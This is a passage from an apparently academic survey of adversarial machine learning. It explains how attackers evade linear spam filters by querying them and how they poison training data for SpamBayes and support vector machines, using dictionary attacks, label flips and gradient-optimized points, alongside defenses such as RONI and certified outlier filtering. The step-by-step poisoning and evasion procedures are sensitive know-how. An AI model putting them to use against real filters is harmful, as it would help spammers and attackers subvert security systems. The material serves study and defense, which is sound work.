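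When nobody was attacking, logistic regression was more accurate than naive Bayes and missed 31% fewer spam messages. But it was much easier to beat with test messages, because it gave some words very large weights. Its most negative weight was nearly five times as large as that of naive Bayes, on a common scale. When Lowd and Meek retrained it with a stronger penalty on large weights, the attacks needed 60% to 100% more words, though it remained easier to beat than naive Bayes.

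### What yes-or-no answers reveal

In a companion paper, *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how many queries an attacker needs in general. Each query reveals only which side of the boundary an input lies on. Two inputs that differ in one feature and get different answers reveal the sign of that feature's weight. If features can take any value, the attacker can also measure the weights.

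If the toy spam filter with a weight of 0.8 for "free" and −1.1 for "meeting" has continuous features, an attacker can work out the ratio of the weights by querying it. The attacker uses binary search to find an input on the boundary, then lowers "free" by 1, which puts the input's score 0.8 below the boundary. Next the attacker lowers "meeting" until the filter's answer changes, which takes a reduction of 0.727. The weight of "meeting" must therefore be 1/0.727 = 1.375 times that of "free", with the opposite sign. Repeating this for each feature reveals all the weights up to a common scale, which doesn't affect the boundary. The attacker can then evade the filter with the least effort by changing only the feature with the largest weight relative to the effort of changing it.

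Lowd and Meek proved that for a linear classifier with continuous features this procedure finds an input that passes at no more than $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum cost, for any chosen $\varepsilon > 0$. The number of queries is polynomial in the number of features and in the number of digits needed to write down the classifier and the attacker's two starting inputs. The theorem rests on several assumptions:

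- The attacker knows the features and can submit any combination of values.
- The attacker starts with one input that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts.
- The classifier doesn't change, and its answers contain no noise.
- The cost of an input is $\sum_i a_i |x_i - x^a_i|$, where $x^a$ is the input the attacker would ideally send and every $a_i$ is positive.

Features that record only whether a word is present are harder to attack, because the attacker cannot make fractional changes. Even deciding whether a given word ever affects the filter's decision is NP-complete. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can use a polynomial number of queries to find a message that passes with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from the accepted message, which may differ from the ideal spam in hundreds of words. The attacker then undoes any unnecessary change,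 replaces any two changes with one when the message still passes, and stops when neither step works. If a passing message with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would help more than the two least useful current changes combined, so the attacker would have found another replacement.

On the Hotmail data, the algorithm did better than the theorem guarantees. In over half the runs, its messages needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum, and in the worst run they needed at most 50% more. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median number of queries was 261,000 against naive Bayes and 119,000 against logistic regression. With only the 1,000 most common words, the medians fell to 25,000 and 10,000. These figures leave out the 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against logistic regression in which the attacker never found a starting pair near the boundary.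 *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* later extended the polynomial result beyond linear classifiers, to those in which one of the two classes occupies a convex region. Its algorithms don't need to reconstruct the boundary.

Both results concern a filter that stays the same. Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective against good words. In their experiment, good words reduced the amount of spam the filters blocked by between 63% and almost 100%. After retraining on 5,000 recent messages that included the disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much as before the attack. However, the spammer kept using the old word list after the retraining, and Lowd and Meek say they assume "(and hope!)" that filter owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

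### Using the retraining against the filter

Retraining works because the filter learns to associate the spammer's good words with spam. Those words also occur in legitimate mail, so a spammer can deliberately choose words that will make the retrained filter block legitimate messages.

Graham-Cumming made one of the first attempts at poisoning, against a filter that trained itself on its own decisions. He sent it spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word. Each message raised the spam count and so lowered the share of spam containing any other word, which made real spam words look less suspicious. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages past the filter. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or easy to defend against.

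Two years later, in 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did far more damage with about a hundred messages. Their target was SpamBayes, an open-source filter with over 700,000 downloads. It first gives each token (a word or other piece of a message) a raw score between 0 for legitimate and 1 for spam:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{r_S(w)}{r_S(w) + r_H(w)}.$$

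$r_S(w)$ is the share of the spam in the training set that contains the token $w$, and $r_H(w)$ is the same share for legitimate mail. The filter then pulls the score towards a default value $x$, so that it doesn't rely too heavily on rare tokens:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P_S(w).$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the token, and $s$ sets the strength of the default. With $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, a token that has appeared in only one training message, a spam, gets a score of 0.75 instead of 1.

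To score a message $E$, SpamBayes takes the tokens with scores furthest from 0.5, at most 150 of them, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the $n$ that remain by a method the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent significance tests:

$$I(E) = \frac{1 + H(E) - S(E)}{2}, \qquad H(E) = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \ln f(w)\Big).$$

Here $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, and $S(E)$ is the same as $H(E)$ with $1 - f(w)$ in place of $f(w)$. Two tokens that both score 0.9 give a message score of 0.96, two that score 0.1 give 0.04, and one of each gives 0.5. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if its score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

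Nelson and colleagues assumed that an organization regularly retrains SpamBayes on the mail it receives. The attacker can write the body of the attack emails but has little control over their headers. The emails always enter the training set labeled as spam, which they are, so correct labeling does not prevent the attack.

Suppose the training set contains 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a word occurs in 2 spam and 20 legitimate messages. Its raw score is 0.09. After the attacker adds 101 emails that contain the word, the score rises to 0.83. A word that occurs in 50 spam and 500 legitimate messages also starts at 0.09 but rises only to 0.23. The attack is therefore most effective on less common words, and a single email can contain tens of thousands of them. Including one word doesn't reduce the effect on another, and a higher score for a word never lowers the score of a message,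 so the attacker has no reason to leave out any word that could be included.

### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

If the attacker knows nothing about the victim's mail, the best approach is to fill the attack emails with every word the victim might receive. This dictionary attack is meant to make the filter block so much legitimate mail that the victim turns it off. Nelson and colleagues tried one version with the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary and another with the 90,000 most frequent words in Usenet discussion groups. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 emails based on mail from the company Enron, and used ten-fold cross-validation.

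When 101 attack emails made up 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. The spelling dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings. The attack had little effect on how the filter classified spam. The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the emails are very long. When they made up 2% of messages, the Usenet emails contained 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set.

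According to a theorem by Kearns and Li, which Barreno and colleagues summarize, an attacker who controls a fraction $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training data can in general prevent a learner from guaranteeing an error below $\varepsilon$. If the attacker controls 1% of the data, that error is about 1%. SpamBayes did much worse than this minimum because one message can change its scores for tens of thousands of words.

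The focused attack blocks one expected message and leaves other mail largely unaffected. For example, a contractor might try to keep a customer from seeing a rival's bid by sending spam that contains the names of the rival's company, products and employees. Nelson and colleagues picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and had the attacker guess each word of the target correctly with a fixed probability. The training set had 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and the attacker added 300. (The paper gives this as 16% of the training set, but it is 6%.) When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the attack changed the classification of 60% of the targets. With only 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. Partial guesses work because the scores of words in the attack emails rise sharply, while the scores of words the attacker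 missed fall only slightly.

### Rejecting harmful messages and moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences on SpamBayes. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), estimates how much harm each new message would do if the filter trained on it. RONI draws 20 messages from the existing mail for training and 50 for validation, trains once with the new message and once without it, and counts the extra errors that the new message causes on the 50. It repeats this for five draws and rejects the message if the average harm is too great.

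Every dictionary email reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between these values caught all the attack emails and rejected none of the 120 ordinary spam messages tested. The experiment was small, and with only 20 training messages, each email had an unusually large influence, so harmful ones were easier to spot. In *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, Van Gasse (2008) quotes another member's suggestion that the project might implement RONI, and says he already did something similar by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

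RONI could not distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam. Focused attack emails affect how the filter classifies one future message, so the damage may not appear in a validation set of old mail.

The second defence adjusts the two thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail even when both exceed the old thresholds. The defence trains a filter on half of the training data, scores the other half, and chooses the thresholds that best separate the two classes in that half. Under dictionary attacks that poisoned up to 10% of the training data, the adjusted filter never labelled a legitimate message as spam and labelled only a moderate number "unsure". But it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even with 1% poisoning, so users would still have had to sort through it. Nelson and colleagues did not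 report a test of this defence against the focused attack. It would probably do little against that attack, which moves one legitimate message up among the spam, where no threshold can separate it from them.

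## Poisoning a support vector machine

SpamBayes scores each word separately, so an attacker can see which words to put in an email without computing anything. An SVM sets all its weights together, and the effect of one poisoned example depends on the rest of the training set. To do much damage, attackers need an algorithm that takes this into account, either to choose which existing labels to change or to design new examples.

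### Choosing which labels to flip

Some systems let outsiders supply labels. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) mentions spam filters that learn from their users' reports, and PDFRate, an online tool that detects malicious PDF files and can ask users to check its decisions. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) had already shown that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert an SVM.

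An attacker who can flip at most $m$ labels wants the retrained SVM to do as badly as possible on the correct labels. Finding the best set of flips is NP-hard, and there are more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ ways to choose just 20 labels out of 300. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried an exhaustive search on a 12-core workstation and abandoned it after a month.

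Their faster method, ALFA, looks for wrong labels that the original classifier $f$ fits badly but a retrained classifier $f_z$ would fit well. If $z_i$ is the label of example $i$ after the attack, $w$ is the weight vector of $f_z$, and $\ell(s) = \max(0, 1-s)$ is the hinge loss, ALFA minimizes

$$\tfrac12 \lVert w \rVert^2 + C\sum_i \Big[\ell\big(z_i f_z(x_i)\big) - \ell\big(z_i f(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

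This replaces the conflict between attacker and learner with a single minimization, because the learner also wants $f_z$ to fit the labels it receives. ALFA alternates between two steps. With the flips fixed, it trains an SVM on the altered labels. With that SVM fixed, it chooses the flips again. Let $s$ be an example's signed score under the original classifier and $s'$ its signed score under the retrained one, both measured against the correct label. Flipping the example lowers the objective by

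$$\big[\ell(-s) - \ell(s)\big] - \big[\ell(-s') - \ell(s')\big],$$

and ALFA flips the $m$ examples with the largest values. An example with $s = 3$ and $s' = -2$ gets 4 + 3 = 7. One with $s = 5$ and $s' = 4$ gets only 6 − 5 = 1. It lies further from the original boundary, but the retrained classifier would still treat its flipped label as a mistake, so the flip would be largely wasted.

ALFA has no retrained classifier in the first round, so it sets that classifier's losses to zero and starts by flipping the labels of the examples furthest on the correct side of the boundary. Later rounds replace flips that don't work well together. The method usually settles within 5 to 10 rounds, which takes about three seconds for 300 examples.

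### Chosen flips against random flips

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert compared ALFA with three simpler rules, which flip labels at random, nearest the boundary, or furthest from it. On two artificial datasets with 100 training examples, 20 random flips hardly changed the error. ALFA's 20 flips raised the error of an SVM with an RBF kernel from 3.2% to 32.4% on one dataset and from 5.1% to 40.8% on the other. Random flips occur on both sides of the boundary and partly cancel out, while ALFA's flips push the boundary in the same direction. Flipping the labels nearest the boundary does the least damage, because an SVM already tolerates some misfits there.

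They then measured, on ten public datasets, what share of the labels each rule had to flip before the SVM was wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing. The table gives the average percentage over the ten datasets for 100, 200 and 300 training examples.

| Labels flipped | Linear, 100 | Linear, 200 | Linear, 300 | RBF, 100 | RBF, 200 | RBF, 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.6 | 41.6 | 42.5 | 17.5 | 26.9 | 31.9 |
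| Nearest first | 68.1 | 70.8 | 71.9 | 45.7 | 62.9 | 67.4 |
| Furthest first | 29.7 | 27.5 | 26.6 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 19.7 |
| ALFA | 29.5 | 27.3 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 11.0 | 12.6 |

For the RBF kernel, ALFA needed the fewest flips on every dataset. In Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's results for the linear kernel with 200 training examples, flipping the furthest labels took fewer flips than ALFA on four of the ten datasets and the same number on a fifth, which contradicts their claim that ALFA needed the fewest for this kernel too. ALFA's extra computation therefore gains an attacker little against a linear SVM.

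The RBF figures also overstate the attack's strength. On the dataset covtype, with 100 training examples, ALFA reduced the classifier to guessing by flipping 1.4% of the labels, but random flips did the same at only 2.5%. The classifier was therefore probably not much better than guessing before any labels were flipped.

The 2011 paper proposed a simple correction to the SVM's kernel matrix (the table of kernel values between training examples) as a defence. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attacked an SVM that used this correction and found that it resisted random flips, but ALFA still degraded it greatly. Defences designed for accidental labelling errors can therefore fail against deliberate attacks.

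The two groups worked together on the 2015 paper, which revised both of their earlier attacks and added two. One of the new attacks builds clusters of labels that do more damage together. The other temporarily lets labels take values between and beyond −1 and +1, follows the gradient of the SVM's error, and converts the values back into ordinary labels as it goes. This use of the gradient comes from an attack that changes the features of a training example.

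### Designing a new training example

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, add an example to the training set and adjust its features step by step to increase the SVM's error. The attacker chooses the label $y_c$ of this attack point at the start and keeps it, so only the features $x_c$ change. To measure the damage, the attacker draws a validation set and adds up the hinge loss of the poisoned SVM on it:

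$$L(x_c) = \sum_k \max\big(0,\; 1 - y_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\big).$$

Here $k$ runs over the validation examples, and $f_{x_c}$ is the SVM trained on the original data plus the attack point. The hinge loss replaces the number of errors, which changes only in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

This is the two-level problem of poisoning again, since every change to $x_c$ changes the trained SVM. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov avoid retraining for every possible change by predicting how the SVM will respond to a small one. The prediction uses the optimality conditions of SVM training. Let $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$, and let $g_i$ be the amount by which an example's signed score exceeds 1:

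$$g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1 = \sum_j Q_{ij}\alpha_j + y_i b - 1.$$

At the solution, every training example belongs to one of three sets.

| Set | $\alpha_i$ | $g_i$ | Position of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | between 0 and $C$ | 0 | exactly on the edge of the margin |
| Error | $C$ | below 0 | inside the margin or misclassified |
| Reserve | 0 | above 0 | beyond the margin, on the correct side |

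The values must also satisfy $\sum_i y_i\alpha_i = 0$.

Suppose the attacker moves $x_c$ so slightly that every example stays in its set. The error examples keep $\alpha = C$ and the reserve examples keep $\alpha = 0$. Normally the attack point is itself an error example, because it has the wrong label. Only the offset $b$ and the $\alpha$ values of the margin examples can respond, and they must respond in a way that keeps every margin example at $g = 0$. Writing $s$ for the margin examples and $u$ for one feature of the attack point, differentiating the conditions gives

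$$Q_{ss}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial u} + y_s\frac{\partial b}{\partial u} = -\alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial u}, \qquad y_s^{\top}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial u} = 0.$$

This is a system of linear equations with one unknown for each margin example and one for the offset. Its solution shows how the SVM moves, and the effect on the validation loss follows from the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = -\sum_{k:\,g_k<0}\left( Q_{ks}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial u} + \alpha_c\frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial u} + y_k\frac{\partial b}{\partial u}\right).$$

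The sum includes only validation examples with a positive hinge loss. (The final formula printed in the 2012 paper lacks the minus sign that the definition of $L$ requires. Anyone who implements it as printed would move the attack point in the wrong direction.)

### A small example

Suppose $C = 1$ and the training set consists of positive examples at (1, 0) and (1.5, 1) and a negative example at (−1, 0). The SVM learns the score $f(x) = x_1$, so its boundary is the vertical axis. The examples at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are on the edges of the margin, each with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the one at (1.5, 1) is in reserve, with $\alpha = 0$.

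The attacker adds a point at (1.5, 2) with a negative label. The retrained SVM has the score $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$, so the boundary has turned by 45 degrees. A positive validation example at (1, 2) used to score 1 and now scores −1, which is an error with a hinge loss of 2.

The linear system gives the direction in which to move the attack point next. If the point moves right by a small distance $\delta$, the $\alpha$ values of both margin examples rise by $0.5\delta$, which cancels the effect of the move, so the boundary stays where it is. If it moves up by $\delta$, neither the $\alpha$ values nor the offset change, the score becomes $x_1 - (1+\delta)x_2$, and the loss on the validation example rises by $2\delta$. The gradient of that loss is therefore (0, 2), and the attacker moves the point straight up.

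In this example, the prediction is exact until the attack point reaches a height of about 2.16. At that height, the point meets the edge of the margin and leaves the error set, so the attacker has to set up a new linear system.

### Linear and RBF kernels

The attack point enters the gradient only through the kernel, so the attacker can adapt the method to a different kernel by changing one derivative. For a linear kernel the derivative of $K(x_i, x_c)$ with respect to $x_c$ is simply $x_i$. For an RBF kernel it is

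$$2\gamma K(x_i, x_c)(x_i - x_c).$$

With a linear kernel, the derivative is the same wherever the attack point is. A point far from the rest of the data can therefore have a very large influence, so the attacker has to limit its position, for example with a minimum and maximum value for each feature. With an RBF kernel, the derivative shrinks as the attack point moves away from the other examples, so the most damaging position is usually among or near them.

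Earlier attacks of this kind on non-linear classifiers found a point in the larger space that the kernel represents, but an attacker has no practical way to submit such a point. The 2012 attack works with the original features throughout.

### The full procedure

The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the original training data.
2. Copy an example from the class to attack, give it the opposite label and add it to the training set.
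3. Update the SVM to include the attack point, starting from the existing solution.
4. Solve the linear system and compute the gradient of the validation loss.
5. Move the attack point a small fixed distance in the direction of the gradient. If a feature goes beyond its limit, move the point back to the limit.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the validation loss rises by less than a chosen amount.

The starting point matters because $\alpha_c$ multiplies every term of the gradient. If the attack point begins too close to the region where its label would be correct, it may become a reserve example. Its $\alpha_c$ is then zero, so the gradient vanishes and the attack gets stuck. The steps must be small because a large one could move examples from one set to another, which would make the prediction wrong.

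The procedure finds a local maximum of the loss, so a better position for the attack point may exist elsewhere. To see how much this matters, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov generated two classes of points in the plane from Gaussian distributions centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with 25 training examples and 500 validation examples per class. With only two features, they could train an SVM for each possible position of the attack point and map the resulting error. For the RBF kernel, the procedure reached a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which was also the position with the most classification errors in the mapped area. For the linear kernel, it ended in a corner of the permitted box, as expected when the loss keeps growing with distance.

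### One added digit

The paper's best-known result concerns MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels, which gives 784 features between 0 and 1. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov trained linear SVMs to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0. They trained each SVM on 100 images, and the attacker used 500 others for validation.

The attacks started with a 7 labelled as 1, a 9 labelled as 8, and a 4 labelled as 0. As each attack progressed, the image came to look more like the digit it was labelled as. The lower part of the 7 straightened, the bottom of the 9 became rounder, and the 4 acquired a ring of noise that made it resemble a 0. In the runs shown in the paper, changing the pixels of this one added image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The lower figures already include the effect of the mislabelled image with its original pixels,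 so the increase comes from the optimization.

These runs were not typical. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014), which describes the same experiment, explains that each run was the best of five attempts from different starting points. The paper contrasts this with a second experiment, in which the attacker added several images one at a time without restarts and the results were averaged over many random training sets. There the attacker had to control at least 4% to 6% of the training data, or about four to six images instead of one, to reach the same error. The results also varied widely from run to run, which both papers attribute to the small training and validation sets.

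A training set of 100 images is very small for 784 features, so a linear SVM can easily turn its boundary to fit one strange image. The experiment shows that a single example can do this much damage under conditions that favour the attacker, but it doesn't show how often that happens in practice.

The attacker also knew the whole training set and could therefore reproduce the SVM exactly. Biggio, Corona and colleagues admit that this is very difficult in practice and describe the result as a worst case. They suggest that an attacker could collect similar data instead, for example by recording network traffic to attack an intrusion detector, but they did not test this.

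Another strong assumption is that the attacker controls the label. A spammer can send any message, but the recipient decides whether to mark it as spam. This may be less of a problem for the MNIST attack than it seems, because the attack makes the image look more like its false label, though a careful person would still recognize many of the altered digits. The attacker must also turn the optimized features into a real object. This is easy for an image, whose features are its pixels, but for email the attacker has to write a message that produces those features.

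The attack works partly because the hinge loss has no upper limit. An example far on the wrong side of the boundary still affects it as strongly as one just inside the margin. Biggio, Corona and colleagues suggest studying losses that level off, such as the ramp loss, which limit any one example's influence. But training is then no longer convex, so it takes more computation and may end in a local minimum.

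### From SVMs to other learners

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, extended the approach to a broad family of learning algorithms and demonstrated it on SVMs, logistic regression and linear regression. The method again starts from the conditions that hold when training is complete. Suppose a learner finds parameters $\theta$ by minimizing a smooth objective $J(\theta, x_c)$. At the minimum, the gradient of $J$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero, and it must remain zero when the attack point moves. This gives

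$$\frac{\partial \theta}{\partial x_c} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial\theta\,\partial x_c},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ with respect to $\theta$. The attacker multiplies this by the gradient of the validation loss with respect to $\theta$ to find out how to change $x_c$.

For logistic regression, the attacker doesn't have to track margin, error and reserve sets, because the solution changes smoothly however far the attack point moves. But $H$ has a row and a column for every parameter, which would mean 785 of each for a pair of MNIST digits. The linear system for the SVM has only one equation per margin example and one more for the offset.

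In his slides *Machine Teaching* (2015), Zhu presents a general form of the problem, in which somebody chooses training data to lead a learner to a particular result:

$$\min_{D}\; R(\theta) + \lambda E(D) \quad \text{where } \theta \text{ is what the learner produces from } D.$$

$R$ measures how far the learner is from the desired result, and $E$ measures the effort of preparing the dataset $D$. For example, $R$ could be the squared distance between $\theta$ and parameters the attacker chose in advance. The attacker could use this to make a spam filter ignore one particular word while leaving its other weights almost unchanged. The scheme also covers other goals, such as raising the error on a validation set.

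These methods assume that training reaches an exact minimum, and solving for $H^{-1}$ takes a lot of computation when a model has many parameters. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues introduced back-gradient optimization, which treats training as a series of update steps and computes how a change to the attack point would affect them. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) explains that the method runs the learning process in reverse to keep the computation manageable. It also handles problems with more than two classes. Muñoz-González and colleagues tested it on spam filtering, malware detection and handwritten digits, and found that examples designed against one kind of model also worked reasonably well against others. The method still creates one poisoned example at a time, so a large attack requires a lot of computation.

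All of these attacks require a learner whose solution changes gradually with its training data. A decision tree's solution doesn't change gradually, so an attacker who wants to poison a tree needs a method that doesn't use a gradient, such as flipping labels.

### Larger training sets

The label-flip experiments of 2012 used at most 300 training examples, and the digit experiments used 100. A single poisoned example should matter much less in a large training set. In logistic regression, $H$ is mainly a sum over the training examples, so it grows roughly in proportion to their number, and one attack point moves the parameters correspondingly less. In an SVM, no example can have an $\alpha$ above $C$, and a larger training set contains more correct examples to counteract the poisoned one. An attacker would then have to control a certain fraction of the data rather than a fixed number of examples.

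Xiao, Xiao and Eckert's results for the linear kernel fit this expectation. As the training set grew from 100 to 300 examples, the share of labels that ALFA had to flip stayed between 26% and 30%, so the number of flips rose from about 30 to about 78. For the RBF kernel, the share itself rose, from 8.0% to 12.6%. These figures don't suggest that the attack gets easier as the training set grows, but extrapolating from 300 examples to the hundreds of thousands that a commercial spam filter may use is risky.

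The kernel also affects the risk. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues cite a theoretical result that small changes to the training data have limited influence on classifiers like the SVM if the kernel is bounded, as the RBF kernel is. In the label-flip experiments, however, the RBF classifiers failed after far fewer flips than the linear ones. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert attribute this to the RBF kernel spreading the examples thinly over an infinite-dimensional space, so that each flipped label has a large effect on the boundary around it.

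A large training set is not a sufficient defence, since the dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed only 1% of 10,000 messages. Datasets also differ in how much poisoning they can withstand. With 200 training examples and a linear kernel, ALFA needed to flip 17% of the labels on one dataset and 44% on another. Later researchers investigated which properties of a dataset make it resistant.

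## Securing logistic regression and SVMs against poisoned training data

The dictionary attack on SpamBayes did far more damage than the minimum an attacker can force on any learner, which Kearns and Li (1993) proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*. In their model, each training example is genuine with probability $1-\beta$. Otherwise it is chosen by an attacker who has unlimited computing power and knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state. A learner can guarantee an error below 10% for every distribution of inputs only if $\beta$ is less than $0.1/(1+0.1)$, or about 9.1%.

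*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) restates the proof, which describes two cases that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose one message makes up 10% of all mail, and the learner has to find out whether it is spam. Out of every 110 training examples, 100 are genuine, and 10 of those are this message with its correct label. The attacker adds the other 10, which are the same message with the wrong label. The learner receives the message equally often with each label, however much data it collects, and if it guesses wrong, its error is 10%.

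A learner that always makes the same prediction for the same input cannot get its error below about $\beta/(1-\beta)$, and it can reach that level by minimizing the number of training errors. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) proves that a learner that randomizes its predictions can get arbitrarily close to half that error, which is the lowest possible. With 10% malicious data, the minimum falls from 11.1% to 5.6%. In the example above, the learner would toss a coin to label the disputed message each time it arrives and would be wrong half the time.

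SVMs and logistic regression can do much worse than this minimum, because they minimize a loss with no upper limit instead of the number of training errors. The survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes a general way to make an efficient learner tolerate malicious data, as long as it makes up no more than roughly $\log(s)/s$ of the training data, where $s$ is the number of examples the learner needs when the data are clean. For $s = 1{,}000$, that is about 0.7%.

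### A limit on every attack

Testing a defence against known attacks doesn't show how it would fare against a better attack. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) calculates how much damage any attack could do to a model owner who first removes outliers and then trains a linear classifier. The attacker sees all $n$ clean training examples, knows the filter and the learning algorithm, and adds $\varepsilon n$ examples, but cannot alter the clean ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the attacker adds 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, so 2.9% of the combined data is poisoned. By Kearns and Li's theorem, the unavoidable error is then 3%.

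The filter combines two rules. Both use the class centroids, where $\mu_y$ is the average feature vector of the examples with label $y$:

$$\text{sphere:}\;\; \lVert x - \mu_y \rVert \le r_y, \qquad \text{slab:}\;\; \big|(x-\mu_y)\cdot(\mu_y - \mu_{-y})\big| \le s_y.$$

The sphere rule removes examples that are too far from their class centroid in any direction. The slab rule uses only the distance along the line between the two centroids, the direction that matters most for telling the classes apart.

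Suppose the centroids are (2, 0) for the positive class and (−2, 0) for the negative class, with $r_y = 4$ and $s_y = 8$. A point at (−1, 0) with a positive label is 3 from its centroid and passes the sphere rule, but the owner removes it because its slab value is 12. A positive point at (2, 5) has a slab value of 0 but fails the sphere rule because it is 5 from its centroid. A positive point at (0.5, 3.5) passes both rules, so an attacker could use it.

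The limit on the damage follows from what training does. Take any linear classifier $\theta$. Training minimizes the total loss, so the classifier that the owner learns from the clean and poisoned data has a total loss no higher than that of $\theta$ on the same data. The loss of $\theta$ on each poisoned example is at most its loss on the worst example that the filter permits. The owner's average loss on the clean data is therefore at most

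$$U(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i) \;+\; \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y),$$

where $\ell$ is the hinge loss, the sum runs over the clean examples, and $F$ is the set of examples that pass the filter. This holds whatever poison the attacker chooses, so one good $\theta$ limits every attack at once. Suppose $\theta$ has an average loss of 0.03 on the clean data and a loss of 0.2 on the worst permitted example. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the owner's loss is at most 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the owner's classifier gets at most 9% of the clean examples wrong.

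The certificate applies to the error on new data only to the extent that two approximations hold. First, the test loss must be close to the loss on the clean training data, which requires a large enough training set and suitable regularization. Second, the filter must not remove so many clean examples that the classifier changes much.

### How the algorithm finds the limit and an attack

The owner wants the $\theta$ with the lowest $U(\theta)$. Steinhardt and colleagues search for it as follows:

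1. Start with a classifier whose weights are all zero.
2. Find the permitted example with the highest loss under the current classifier, and add it to a list.
3. Compute $U$ for the current classifier and keep the lowest value so far.
4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers $U$.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list contains $\varepsilon n$ examples.

For a linear SVM, step 2 finds the lowest signed score in the permitted region for each label. Standard optimization software can do this quickly when the features can take any value.

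The lowest $U$ is the limit, and the list is a candidate attack. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that on large datasets the limit is close to the loss the attack causes, measured as the trained classifier's average loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The gap is at most the algorithm's average regret, which is the amount per round by which its loss exceeds that of the best single classifier in hindsight. For suitable algorithms, the average regret goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. A small gap shows that the limit is not much too pessimistic, at least for the combined loss.

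### Fixed filters and filters computed from poisoned data

Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed that the filter uses the true centroids, which the attacker cannot influence. They tested this filter on two image datasets and two text datasets. MNIST-1-7 contains 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. Dogfish contains 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, each converted by a neural network into 2,048 features. The Enron dataset contains 4,137 emails. IMDB contains 25,000 film reviews, with a feature for each of 89,527 words.

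A real owner doesn't know the true centroids and has to estimate them from the poisoned training data. The researchers therefore repeated the image experiments with estimated centroids.

| Dataset | Centroids | Poison added | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% (limit 7%) |
| Dogfish | true | 30% | 1% | at most 4% (limit 10%) |
| IMDB | true | 3% | 12% | 23% |
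| MNIST-1-7 | estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% |

The "at most" figures are the highest errors caused by any attack tested. These attacks included label flips and a version of the 2012 gradient attack, both of which were weaker than the candidate attack. The gradient method seemed to get stuck in local optima.

The two text datasets were much easier to attack than the image datasets. IMDB has many irrelevant words, which give the attacker more room within the filter without separating the classes any better. The calculated limits for text were also well above the damage the attacks did, partly because word features have to be whole numbers and the calculation ignored this.

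When the defender estimates the centroids from poisoned data, the poisoned examples can change the filter itself. A large group of them in one class shifts that class's centroid, which rotates the line between the centroids and the slab with it. The attacker can then place examples far outside the region that the original slab allowed. This takes a lot of poison, and with 5% or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image datasets were resistant.

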